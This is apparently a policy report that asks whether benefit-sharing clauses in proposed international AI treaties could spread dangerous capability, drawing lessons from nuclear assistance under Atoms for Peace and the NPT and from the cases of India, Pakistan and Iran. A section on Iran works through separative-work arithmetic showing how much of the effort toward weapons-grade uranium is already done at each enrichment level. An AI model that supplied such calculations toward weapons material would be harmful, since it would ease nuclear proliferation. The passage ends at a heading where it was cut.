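# Would Benefit-Sharing Clauses in AI Agreements Spread Dangerous Capability?

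## Background: what benefit-sharing clauses promise

A benefit-sharing clause is a treaty provision that promises states money, services, technology or training in return for joining the treaty or accepting its limits. Several published drafts of international AI agreements contain such a clause, or something close to one, because a country without a large AI industry will probably want something back when other governments ask it to accept limits on a technology it has barely begun to use.

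What makes a technology useful may also make it dangerous. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs if the operators keep the material in the machines for longer. Similarly, biologists could use the same AI model to design a vaccine or to make a virus more lethal, and the chips that run a hospital's diagnostic software can often help to train a new model. A state that receives such technology as a reward for restraint might end up closer to the capability it promised not to seek. Governments have faced this problem before with nuclear energy, and the AI texts borrow from the resulting treaty.

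### The nuclear bargain

After the Second World War, the United States first tried to keep nuclear technology secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them and using that material for power. The Soviet Union nonetheless tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain did so in 1952. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly.

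*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Sophia Hatz and a co-author, describes the policy as a grand bargain in which countries would accept international oversight and limits on weapons work in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and expertise. The policy also served American aims in the Cold War by reinforcing the country's technological lead and helping to contain Soviet influence. The paper adds that the policy sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases, a claim that political scientists have since tested statistically. Peaceful-uses assistance is the name for the help itself, which is nuclear material, equipment, training or advice that one country or agency supplies to another for civilian purposes.

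The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957 with two tasks. The agency promotes civilian nuclear energy, partly through projects that train people and build expertise in member states. It also runs nuclear safeguards, which use inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA may therefore help a country build a nuclear programme and then inspect it.

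The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, turned the bargain into mutual obligations. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also bars every party from supplying them with nuclear material, or with equipment designed to process it, unless safeguards apply.

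Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out what these states get in return. Its first paragraph recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they comply with Articles I and II. (Article I is the matching promise by the nuclear-armed parties not to hand over weapons or help others to get them.) The second paragraph commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Those able to help must also co-operate in developing civilian uses, especially in states without nuclear weapons and with regard to the needs of poorer regions.

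The promise in Article IV is broad, covering the means of production, such as equipment and knowledge, as well as finished products such as electricity or medical isotopes. It is also vague about amounts, since the article contains no list of items, budget or timetable. States still dispute whether the right extends to the most sensitive technologies, such as enrichment.

### What the AI drafts promise

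The AI drafts are even vaguer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes banning AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. Its Article VII, on sharing benefits, is a single sentence, under which states would collaborate in good faith on measures to ensure that the potential benefits of "safe and beneficial" AI systems are "distributed globally".

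Miotti and Wasil do not specify whether the benefits would be money, access to models or hardware, or who would pay for them. The international agency they envisage would handle enforcement, research and changes to the thresholds, but it would not do promotional work as the IAEA does. Article II of the treaty sets one firm limit on sharing by banning the transfer of any system above the cap. States would have to regulate systems in a band just below the cap as potentially dangerous, and it is unclear whether any of those would count as safe enough to share.

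Two longer drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Both date from 2025 and they share much of their wording, so they are easy to confuse:

- *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create a new agency with a council of 15 states, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council.
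- The November 2025 report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts a coalition under the United States and China in charge, each with a veto.

The preambles of both drafts express the aim to "preserve access to the benefits" of AI while avoiding its dangers. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. The AI wording is weaker because preserving access lets states keep what they have, which gives little to a state that has little. Neither draft has an equivalent of the NPT's Article IV, which includes a duty to exchange equipment and information.

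The closest thing to such a duty is a provision in the website draft that would let member states make voluntary contributions, besides their regular dues, for safety research and capacity-building, including "beneficial uses of safe AI". The drafters loosely modelled these activities on the IAEA's network of Nuclear Security Support Centres, which protect nuclear material rather than spread reactors. The November report has no such provision. Its regular budget comes from the members of the governing council, and none of it is set aside for beneficial uses.

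Both drafts cap the amount of computation in a training run, but the agency could grant carve-outs, even above the cap, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. In the website draft, a carve-out needs the support of two-thirds of the council. In the November report, the coalition's technical body decides, and either the United States or China can veto the decision. The November report also describes research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as "permitted and encouraged". These provisions only give permission, which could be useful to a country that already has engineers and chips but would provide nothing to a country that has neither.

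The most concrete benefit in the MIRI drafts is access to compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might, if unsupervised, contribute to superintelligence. Chip sales between parties would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues call this a "positive incentive" to join, although members would mostly be keeping the ability to buy chips that many countries can buy today. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, though Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could block this too.

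The draft agreement is stricter about chip-making equipment, sales of which would have no presumption of approval even between parties. Scher and colleagues explain that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can make them for much longer. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during a 12-month notice period. Parties also could not fund, teach or supply tools for research on the banned list, which would rule out some kinds of technical training.

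Neither draft gives members a claim on each other's AI models. The coalition's officials could test certain new models, but a party would get access to a model it did not train only if the owner agreed. In an appendix describing a hypothetical path to an agreement, Scher and colleagues mention "pooled resource mechanisms" as a way for countries to benefit from AI without the expense of fully independent programmes. They do not describe how the pool would work. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the November draft covers all fifteen articles, and none is about sharing benefits.

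The treaty texts alone are therefore not enough to judge the danger of benefit sharing, because that danger depends almost entirely on which benefits negotiators would later include.

### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of the options. It defines "benefit sharing" broadly, as any effort to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Some people want this to promote economic development, and others want it to make poorer countries less dependent on foreign technology. A treaty clause mainly reflects a further motive, which the paper calls geopolitical, because it offers benefits to win co-operation on safety. The paper sorts what could be shared into three categories, which follow the stages of producing AI.

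*Development resources* are the inputs for making AI systems: compute, skilled people, data, and information about how developers train their models. Governments could, for example, pay for cloud computing in poorer countries, set up a shared pool of chips, or fund training centres and university partnerships.

*Access to systems* means using models that somebody else has built. People may get it through an ordinary application, an interface on which local programmers build their own products, or a model that anyone can download. Subsidies and lower prices in poorer countries would also count.

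*Financial proceeds* are a share of the money made from AI. Companies could commit to giving away profits above some threshold, or governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. An international fund could hold shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing development resources or access to systems could increase risks for everyone through misuse and competition. More people would be able to use powerful systems for surveillance, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and oversight would become harder as the number of users grew. If more developers reach the frontier, each may also feel more pressure to skip safety tests to avoid falling behind. Drawing on work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, they add that sharing technology with a state that is behind could lead it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. They think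 these harms could outweigh the benefits, and that some forms of sharing are practically impossible to reverse.

Sharing money looks safer. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the report, point out that it also gives recipients the most flexibility, though it may do little for countries that want to take part in AI development themselves. But that flexibility also lets a government spend the money on chips and engineers. Whether that matters depends on what the government can buy, which depends on export controls and the other terms of the treaty.

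Resource sharing is also less alarming because the inputs depend on each other. Dennis and colleagues note this dependence when they discuss whether sharing would do recipients much good. Chips are of limited use to a country without people who can run them, and training data is of limited use without chips. A government that wants to build something dangerous faces the same obstacle. A modest transfer of a single input may therefore do little harm if the recipient lacks the others, but much more if it supplies the last one missing.

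The category of access is too broad for judging danger because it covers both hosted access and open-weight models. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider can monitor, limit or end its use, for example by closing the account of a customer who breaks the rules. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

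### What would count as proliferation

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors that did not have it. In this report, a dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, or to develop more powerful AI. Many AI systems have no such ability. When a crop-disease classifier reaches a new country, for example, that is ordinary diffusion of technology, which is the purpose of benefit sharing.

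A country can also gain latent capability, which is the means to build a weapon or a dangerous system fairly quickly, without having built one. Japan is the usual nuclear example, because it has enriched uranium and separated plutonium for civilian purposes but has no bomb. An AI equivalent might be a country with a large chip cluster and several hundred experienced engineers working on permitted projects. Inspectors would have no violation to report, but the country could build a dangerous system quickly if its government decided to.

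A transfer under a benefit-sharing clause could go wrong in three different ways:

- The recipient misuses what it gets. A government that has access to a capable model for medical research, say, uses the model to plan a cyberattack. It does not need to build anything.
- The recipient builds its own dangerous system, with the help of the chips, training or information it received. This could take years, and it may begin only after the state has left the agreement.
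- The transfer travels further. An official sells a copy of the weights, a thief steals them, or a trained engineer takes a job in another country. The recipient government may have acted in good faith throughout.

These risks need separate treatment because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Monitoring by the provider could catch misuse of a hosted model, but it would not stop engineers from taking what they had learned and applying it elsewhere. Good security at the recipient's data centre protects against theft, but not against deliberate misuse by the recipient itself.

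In each case, the relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the risk a transfer adds to what would have existed without it. If a government could download a similar model for free, giving it one adds very little risk, however dangerous the model is. The marginal risk of a sharing clause also depends on what would happen without the clause. If states would have signed the treaty anyway, including the clause might make it riskier. If they would not have signed, they would receive nothing under a treaty but would also have promised nothing. Compared with that outcome, the clause could reduce the overall danger even though the transfers themselves add to it.

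## Did peaceful nuclear assistance spread weapons capability?

Governments have supplied peaceful nuclear assistance for about seventy years, long enough for researchers to compare countries that received a lot with those that received little. Researchers still disagree about its effects. Part of the disagreement is statistical, but much of it arises because some count the agreements that governments signed, some count deliveries of sensitive equipment, and some count power stations.

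### How civilian help could lead to a bomb

Producing the explosive material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. A country can enrich uranium, today usually by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, until it contains enough of the isotope that bombs need. Or it can run a reactor, which turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing also have civilian uses, as parts of the fuel cycle that runs from mining uranium to treating used fuel.

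*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) describes three ways a civilian energy programme might contribute to a weapons programme. A civilian programme provides some of the means, because it trains physicists and engineers and its power reactors make plutonium. It can also supply a motive, since a nuclear agency may lobby for weapons work to gain money or prestige. Finally, it offers political cover, because a government can buy an enrichment plant, say that its reactors need fuel, and cite the right to peaceful technology in Article IV of the NPT.

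A nuclear lobby would mainly make a government more likely to start a weapons programme, while political cover would mainly help it finish one. Better technical means could do both. Researchers therefore study pursuit (taking serious steps towards a weapon) separately from acquisition (getting one).

### India and Pakistan

India is the clearest case of civilian nuclear assistance contributing directly to a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water needed to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but in 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor. The Indian government called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive", as Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine Asterisk, and could therefore say it had kept its promise.

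Even so, the reactor was only part of what India needed. Indian engineers also had to build a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and the government had to want a weapon, or at least the option of one. Miller notes that India used its energy programme to justify building such fuel-cycle facilities. The suppliers had made the choice easier by relying on a promise rather than international inspections of the reactor.

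India's test led exporters to tighten their rules. They drew up a "trigger list" of items to be exported only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected many more countries to follow India and listed ten with the potential and the incentive to do so. By Robichaud's count, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons since then.

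Peaceful-uses assistance played a less direct part in Pakistan. The country's first power reactor began operating in December 1972, about eleven months after it launched its weapons programme. The centrifuge, the most important technology for its bomb, came from the Netherlands and not through an aid project. In the early 1980s China also gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs.

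The IAEA helped Pakistan explore for uranium. Uranium ore is useless as an explosive, but a country that mines its own does not have to buy uranium from foreign suppliers, who might insist on inspections, and it can use the ore to feed an enrichment plant that inspectors never see. The IAEA's help therefore removed one of several obstacles. It is hard to say how much time this saved, because a government as determined as Pakistan's would probably have looked for uranium anyway.

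### What the agreements predict

Two cases cannot show whether assistance usually has this effect. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. In statistical tests, he found that countries that received assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed in them, especially when they also faced security threats.

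The argument is that civilian help lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme. A government with trained scientists and a working reactor can build a bomb more cheaply than one that starts from nothing, so a smaller threat may persuade it to try. This would explain why the combination of help and insecurity matters, and why Fuhrmann found that even mild forms of help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, made countries more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist and that suppliers should reconsider their willingness to help.

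One weakness of the data is that agreements do not always lead to transfers. As Miller points out, more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's dataset signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor in the period it covers. They include Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, but also Iraq, Libya and Syria. If signing an agreement predicts a weapons programme even when little equipment follows, some of the correlation may come from the type of government that signs. This does not explain the whole result, because a country can train many specialists without building a power station.

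Matthew Kroenig looked at a much narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, which he defines as transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to get nuclear weapons, as one would expect. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, also found that the supplier's strategic position was the most important factor in decisions to supply this help, and that the data do not support explanations based on commercial motives.

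From the late 1950s, France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Transfers like this show how much the most sensitive technology can help a weapons program, but they are a poor guide to the effects of an openly negotiated treaty clause, because the supplier may not have wanted to prevent proliferation.

The closest match to a benefit-sharing clause is the IAEA's own technical cooperation. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examines this cooperation from 1972 onwards. Much of it concerns things like cancer treatment and crops rather than reactors. Brown and Kaplow found the link with weapons programmes in projects related to the fuel cycle. They suggest that such projects can help a weapons programme by building infrastructure, giving staff hands-on knowledge they could not get from documents, and putting them in contact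 with foreign specialists. Inspectors can check infrastructure fairly easily, since buildings and equipment stay where they are, but they would find it much harder to account for what staff have learned or whom they have met.

If the danger lies in particular projects, someone has to identify them before the IAEA approves them, and this screening was often poor. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how American officials checked proposed IAEA projects for proliferation risks. It found that few of the project descriptions these officials received went beyond a title. A title might distinguish a project on cattle disease from one on uranium, but it would not show what equipment the IAEA planned to provide or what the trainees would learn to do with it.

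### Why power stations seem to have mattered less

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) soon debated Fuhrmann's article with him in *Correspondence*, which appeared in *International Security*, the journal that had published the article. Miller's later study in the same journal tests the related claim that nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons.

Miller counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction. By this measure, 28 states had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons, including some in dangerous regions, such as Finland and Japan. In five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), the energy programme came before the weapons programme. Of these, only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

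Most of Miller's statistical tests use country-years, in which each observation is one country in one year. The table gives his main comparisons.

| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, if only reactors in operation count | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb, since 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
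| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of weapons work in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row is weak evidence that energy programmes lead to weapons. The risk is more than twice as high with an energy programme, but 0.51% of 780 country-years is only four new weapons programmes. Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes it easier to build a bomb with or without a power station. Once Miller controls for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme are about 1.4 times as high with an energy programme as without one, a difference small enough to be chance. Industrial capacity, by comparison, multiplies the odds by about seven.

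Miller ran nine versions of this test, using three definitions of an energy programme and different sets of controls. In seven of them, countries with energy programmes were less likely to pursue weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. The data give little support to a large effect but do not rule out a modest one. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited power because energy and weapons programmes are both rare.

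Miller's explanation is that energy programmes make weapons easier to build but politically harder to pursue. A power station involves foreign companies, visible construction and usually inspections, so other governments are more likely to notice signs of a weapons programme. American intelligence agencies underestimated weapons programmes much less often when the country also had an energy programme, but they overestimated them more often, so their assessments were not significantly more accurate overall. Miller also warns that the declassified assessments may not be representative.

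An energy programme also gives a country more to lose if it seeks weapons. Most reactors need enriched uranium fuel, and at the time of Miller's study only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type, while 31 had operating nuclear power programmes. In the 1970s the United States threatened to cut off supplies to Taiwan and South Korea, both of which had started weapons programmes. Taiwanese officials discussing the American demands in 1977 noted that nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity, and that the United States controlled the fuel. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, although they also feared losing American military protection.

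This pressure did not always work. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant that later produced uranium for its bombs. It faced sanctions, but its leaders believed that apartheid would keep them in place even if the weapons work stopped. The United States also imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived them when other strategic aims became more important.

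Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they measure different kinds of help. Miller excludes research reactors, but a research reactor made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. His results are therefore reassuring about large power projects but provide little evidence about small research projects and training. He suggests that the political restraints may be weaker for smaller kinds of help. Cancelling a training scheme hurts a government much less than cutting off fuel for its power stations, and by then the trainees have already learned the material.

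### Who asks for help, and who gets it

All of these studies face the problem that governments interested in weapons have a good reason to ask for civilian help. If so, the help may come before the weapons programme without causing it. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for a bomb, with plutonium as a useful side effect of producing power. In that case, the interest in weapons helped to create the energy programme. (The plan backfired, because Sweden came to depend on American technology and fuel that it could not use for weapons without endangering its power supply.)

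Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann finds that governments gave civilian nuclear assistance to strengthen their allies, to build ties with the enemies of their enemies, and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. A country with a powerful enemy may want a bomb for unrelated reasons, which would make assistance look more dangerous than it is. But an ally under American protection may feel less need for its own weapons, which would have the opposite effect.

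Researchers try to correct for this by including rivalries, military disputes and alliances in their models, but they cannot observe leaders' private intentions or assign reactors at random. Miller considers whether suppliers kept reactors away from the riskiest countries, which would hide a real danger. He finds attempts to do so in Libya and Iran. Only the attempt in Libya succeeded, and both countries had already started weapons programmes. Such selection probably does not explain his result, though it cannot be ruled out.

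The number of cases is also very small. Miller counts 17 weapons programmes since 1954, seven of which succeeded, so the classification of one country can change the success rates. He treats North Korea as having no energy programme, although an international consortium briefly began building power reactors there in the early 2000s. Classifying it the other way would change the success rate from 44% to 50% with an energy programme and from 38% to about 29% without one. Even that larger gap would not be statistically significant.

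A finding that help "raises the likelihood" of proliferation is also easy to misread without knowing how likely proliferation was to begin with. Suppose a country has a 0.2% chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, which is roughly Miller's figure for countries without power reactors. Its chance of starting one within thirty years is about 6%. If help multiplied the odds by 1.4, that would rise to about 8%. Most recipients would still never start a weapons programme, and nobody could be sure that help was the reason any particular one did. But if suppliers helped fifty such countries, they should expect about one extra weapons programme over the thirty years. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the suppliers get in return.

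### Could they have managed without help?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, questions whether foreign technology matters as much as this debate assumes. He studied the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries and, according to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with him, spoke to technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations. He concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Ordinary engineering has improved so much since the 1950s that work once at the frontier is now fairly routine.

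If Kemp is right, most peaceful nuclear assistance adds less risk than it did in the 1970s, because a determined government could do without it. Refusing help would therefore not achieve much. Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide, so a state that built one secretly might attract less attention than a state with a large, internationally supplied power programme.

Some evidence suggests that this argument has limits. Several of the countries that have caused the most concern did not develop centrifuges on their own. The technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea, as Wood and colleagues, including Kemp, had described six years earlier. A country that could have built centrifuges independently might have done so more slowly, or not at all.

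In an early American study, included in the National Security Archive's declassified collection *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the contractor Union Carbide similarly judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. A delay of several years can be valuable because a government may fall or a threat may fade in that time.

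Kemp also recognises that some states struggle to run a research programme. He says Libya and possibly Iraq were held back by their own institutions, and thinks restrictions on technology can make such weaknesses worse. Hands-on help would presumably be most dangerous in these states, because it could supply the organisation and experience they lack. Nextgov reports that Kemp still considers export controls useful for slowing the spread of more advanced centrifuges.

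### The kind of help and the motive

Civilian nuclear programmes seem to have spread latent capability much more widely than weapons. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring a bomb, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes. Some of these countries may have gained bargaining power just from being able to build a bomb. Kemp argues that most states with this ability seem content to keep it in reserve, because they value good economic and security relations with countries such as the United States more than an arsenal.

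The evidence that assistance spread weapons capability is strongest for enrichment and reprocessing technology, because these plants can make bomb material and small energy programmes rarely need them. It is weaker for fuel-cycle advice, training and research reactors, where studies find a link that selection could partly explain. There is little evidence that power stations alone caused much proliferation, at least while suppliers were monitoring them and were willing to cut off the fuel.

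The recipient's motive mattered at least as much as the kind of help, and suppliers had far less control over it. They could sell a reactor without a reprocessing plant, but they had to guess what a government would want twenty years later. The Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's 2012 book *Atomic Assistance* lists American civilian nuclear assistance to Iran from 1957 to 1979 among his cases. That assistance ended in the year of the Iranian revolution, when a government hostile to the United States inherited whatever the assistance had built.

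## Iran: which help built the capability

The government that took power in Iran in 1979 inherited a small research reactor, two unfinished power reactors and a group of trained scientists, many of whom soon left. It had no enrichment plant. By June 2025, Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs, if it enriched the material a little further. Several governments and a smuggling network had helped it, but only some of this help was peaceful-uses assistance.

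### American help under the Shah

The United States and Iran signed a civil nuclear co-operation agreement in 1957, as part of Atoms for Peace. It led mainly to a 5-megawatt research reactor, which started up in Tehran in 1967. The United States also supplied a few kilograms of highly enriched fuel for the reactor, too little for a bomb.

Wesolowsky (2015) writes that a shortage of experts kept Iran from using the reactor for nearly a decade. The shortage became more obvious in 1974, when the Shah announced plans for 23 power reactors within twenty years. Burr (2009) writes in *The history of Iran's nuclear energy program* that the plan's size and some of its aims led officials in Washington to ask whether Iran might want weapons. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2009) show that the Ford and Carter administrations had the same worry, while the Shah insisted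 that Iran had a national right to the technology. The United States never delivered a power reactor. West Germany began building two at Bushehr but left them unfinished after the revolution.

From 1975, Iran paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to train nuclear engineers for its programme. The number of students is uncertain. Bergen gave it as 23 in *MIT Student Coalition Attacks Nuclear Training for Iranians*, while Breindel gave it as 57 in *MIT Ad Hoc Committee Named After Iranian-Linked Dispute*.

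Accounts of what the students did next differ even more. The Tech's *Iran's Nuclear Vision Initially Glimpsed at Institute* (2007) reported that at least three of them spent their careers building Iran's nuclear programme. In WILL's *Born In The USA*, a public radio report, the analyst Ali Vaez says most of the people who returned and ran the programme had trained at MIT. Both could be true if Vaez is counting only a small group of leaders, or including Iranians who studied at MIT outside the special course. Ali Akbar Salehi, for example, earned a doctorate there in 1977 and later headed Iran's atomic energy organisation.

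The Tehran reactor later helped the programme in two ways its suppliers had not intended. Around 1990, Iranian scientists irradiated uranium in it and separated small amounts of plutonium without telling inspectors. The amounts were far too small for a weapon, but the scientists would have learned the chemistry. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) still lists the laboratory where they did some of this work. The reactor also gave Iran a justification for higher enrichment. Argentina had converted it to run on fuel enriched to 20%, and in 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to that level, saying the reactor needed more fuel.

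### Chinese and Russian help

China's help came closer to the sensitive part of the fuel cycle. The Shah's government had planned, with French help, a nuclear research centre at Isfahan to train staff for the power stations. After the revolution, China became the centre's main supplier and provided several very small research reactors, which are useful for teaching but produce almost no plutonium.

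Two other Chinese transfers mattered more. In 1991 China sent Iran about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium, which Iran did not declare to the IAEA until 2003. Some of it was uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and Iranian engineers used a little to test their first machines. China also agreed to build a plant at Isfahan to convert uranium ore into this gas. China withdrew in 1997 under American pressure, but Iran kept the design information and finished the plant itself. Inspectors pieced most of this together from Iran's statements and records after 2003, so the outline is well documented, though Iran had reasons to play down its intentions.

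Russia agreed in 1995 to complete one of the Bushehr reactors, which began supplying electricity in 2011. It also planned to sell Iran a centrifuge plant, but the sale fell through after American objections. Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr, so Iran has no practical need to enrich uranium for that reactor. Russia has also agreed to take back the used fuel, along with the plutonium it contains. Bushehr has given Iran operating experience and some political cover, but there is little sign that it contributed directly to the enrichment programme.

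### The centrifuges

Iran decided to pursue enrichment in 1985, during its war with Iraq, which was attacking Iranian troops with chemical weapons. Two years later it bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts from associates of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had taken the technology from the Netherlands. In the mid-1990s Khan's network sold Iran more drawings, including some for a better centrifuge, and parts for about 500 machines. These were secret commercial sales with no safeguards and no civilian project, so they do not count as peaceful-uses assistance.

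The evidence for the sales is strong. Iran admitted to them once inspectors began asking questions, and inspectors also found traces of highly enriched uranium on its equipment. The IAEA later judged most of these traces consistent with contamination on parts from Pakistan. It is less certain whether Iran has disclosed everything it bought.

The drawings alone did not give Iran a working plant. Centrifuges spin so fast that small faults in balance or materials can destroy them, and Iran did not enrich uranium in a full chain of machines until 2006, nineteen years after its first purchase. Iranian engineers then learned to mass-produce the old model and developed others that do several times as much work. They also built the underground plants at Natanz and Fordow, and by the 2010s many important parts of the programme were Iran's own work.

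Masud Naraghi, a physicist who had worked in the Shah's civilian nuclear programme, took part in the 1987 talks with Khan's associates. Peaceful assistance had helped to create the organisation whose staff knew what to buy, though it had not supplied the centrifuge.

### Why a fuel plant is most of the way to a bomb plant

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. A country that has enriched uranium to 5% has already done most of the work needed to reach 90%.

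Engineers measure this work in separative work units. They first assign each kilogram of uranium a value, which depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium becomes purer in either one. The work equals the total value of the uranium that leaves the plant, both product and waste, minus the value of the uranium that went in:

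work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed.

To produce 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, with waste that still contains 0.3% uranium-235, a country has to start with 218.25 kg of natural uranium. Enriching this to 5% gives 19.09 kg of product and 199.16 kg of waste. The values per kilogram are 2.650 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is 50.6 + 1,149.4 − 1,062.6, or about 137 separative work units. Enriching the 5% product to 90% takes only another 56. The table gives the same calculation for other levels.

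| Enrichment reached | Uranium still to process, per kg of 90% product | Work still needed (units) | Share of work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 kg | 193 | 0% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 56 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 | 98% |

This is because enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238. By the time the uranium reaches 5% uranium-235, the plant has discarded 91% of the material it started with, so the later stages have much less to process.

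A large power reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of new fuel a year. Enriching that fuel to 4.5% takes about 125,000 units of separative work. The same work could produce about 650 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, enough for more than twenty bombs. A country that can fuel even one power station from its own centrifuges therefore has a great deal of latent weapons capability, whatever its intentions. It would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal and build a working weapon, and an enrichment plant does not help with either.

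### From the 2015 deal to the 60% stockpile

The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran denies this. After years of sanctions and negotiation, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride. By the formula above, that stockpile would not have been enough for one bomb, even if Iran had enriched all of it further.

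The deal left Iran with its knowledge and some of its centrifuges, and the limits depended on continued political support. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year and in April 2021 started enriching to 60%, a level with little civilian use. The Stimson Center noted in 2023 that Iran had enough material for four or five bombs.

The 60% stockpile then grew quickly, reaching 408.6 kg in May 2025, almost 50% more than in the IAEA's February report (Fortune, 2025). By 13 June the IAEA's estimate was 440.9 kg, alongside about six tonnes of uranium enriched to no more than 5%. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so its capability was apparently still latent.

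### What survived the bombing

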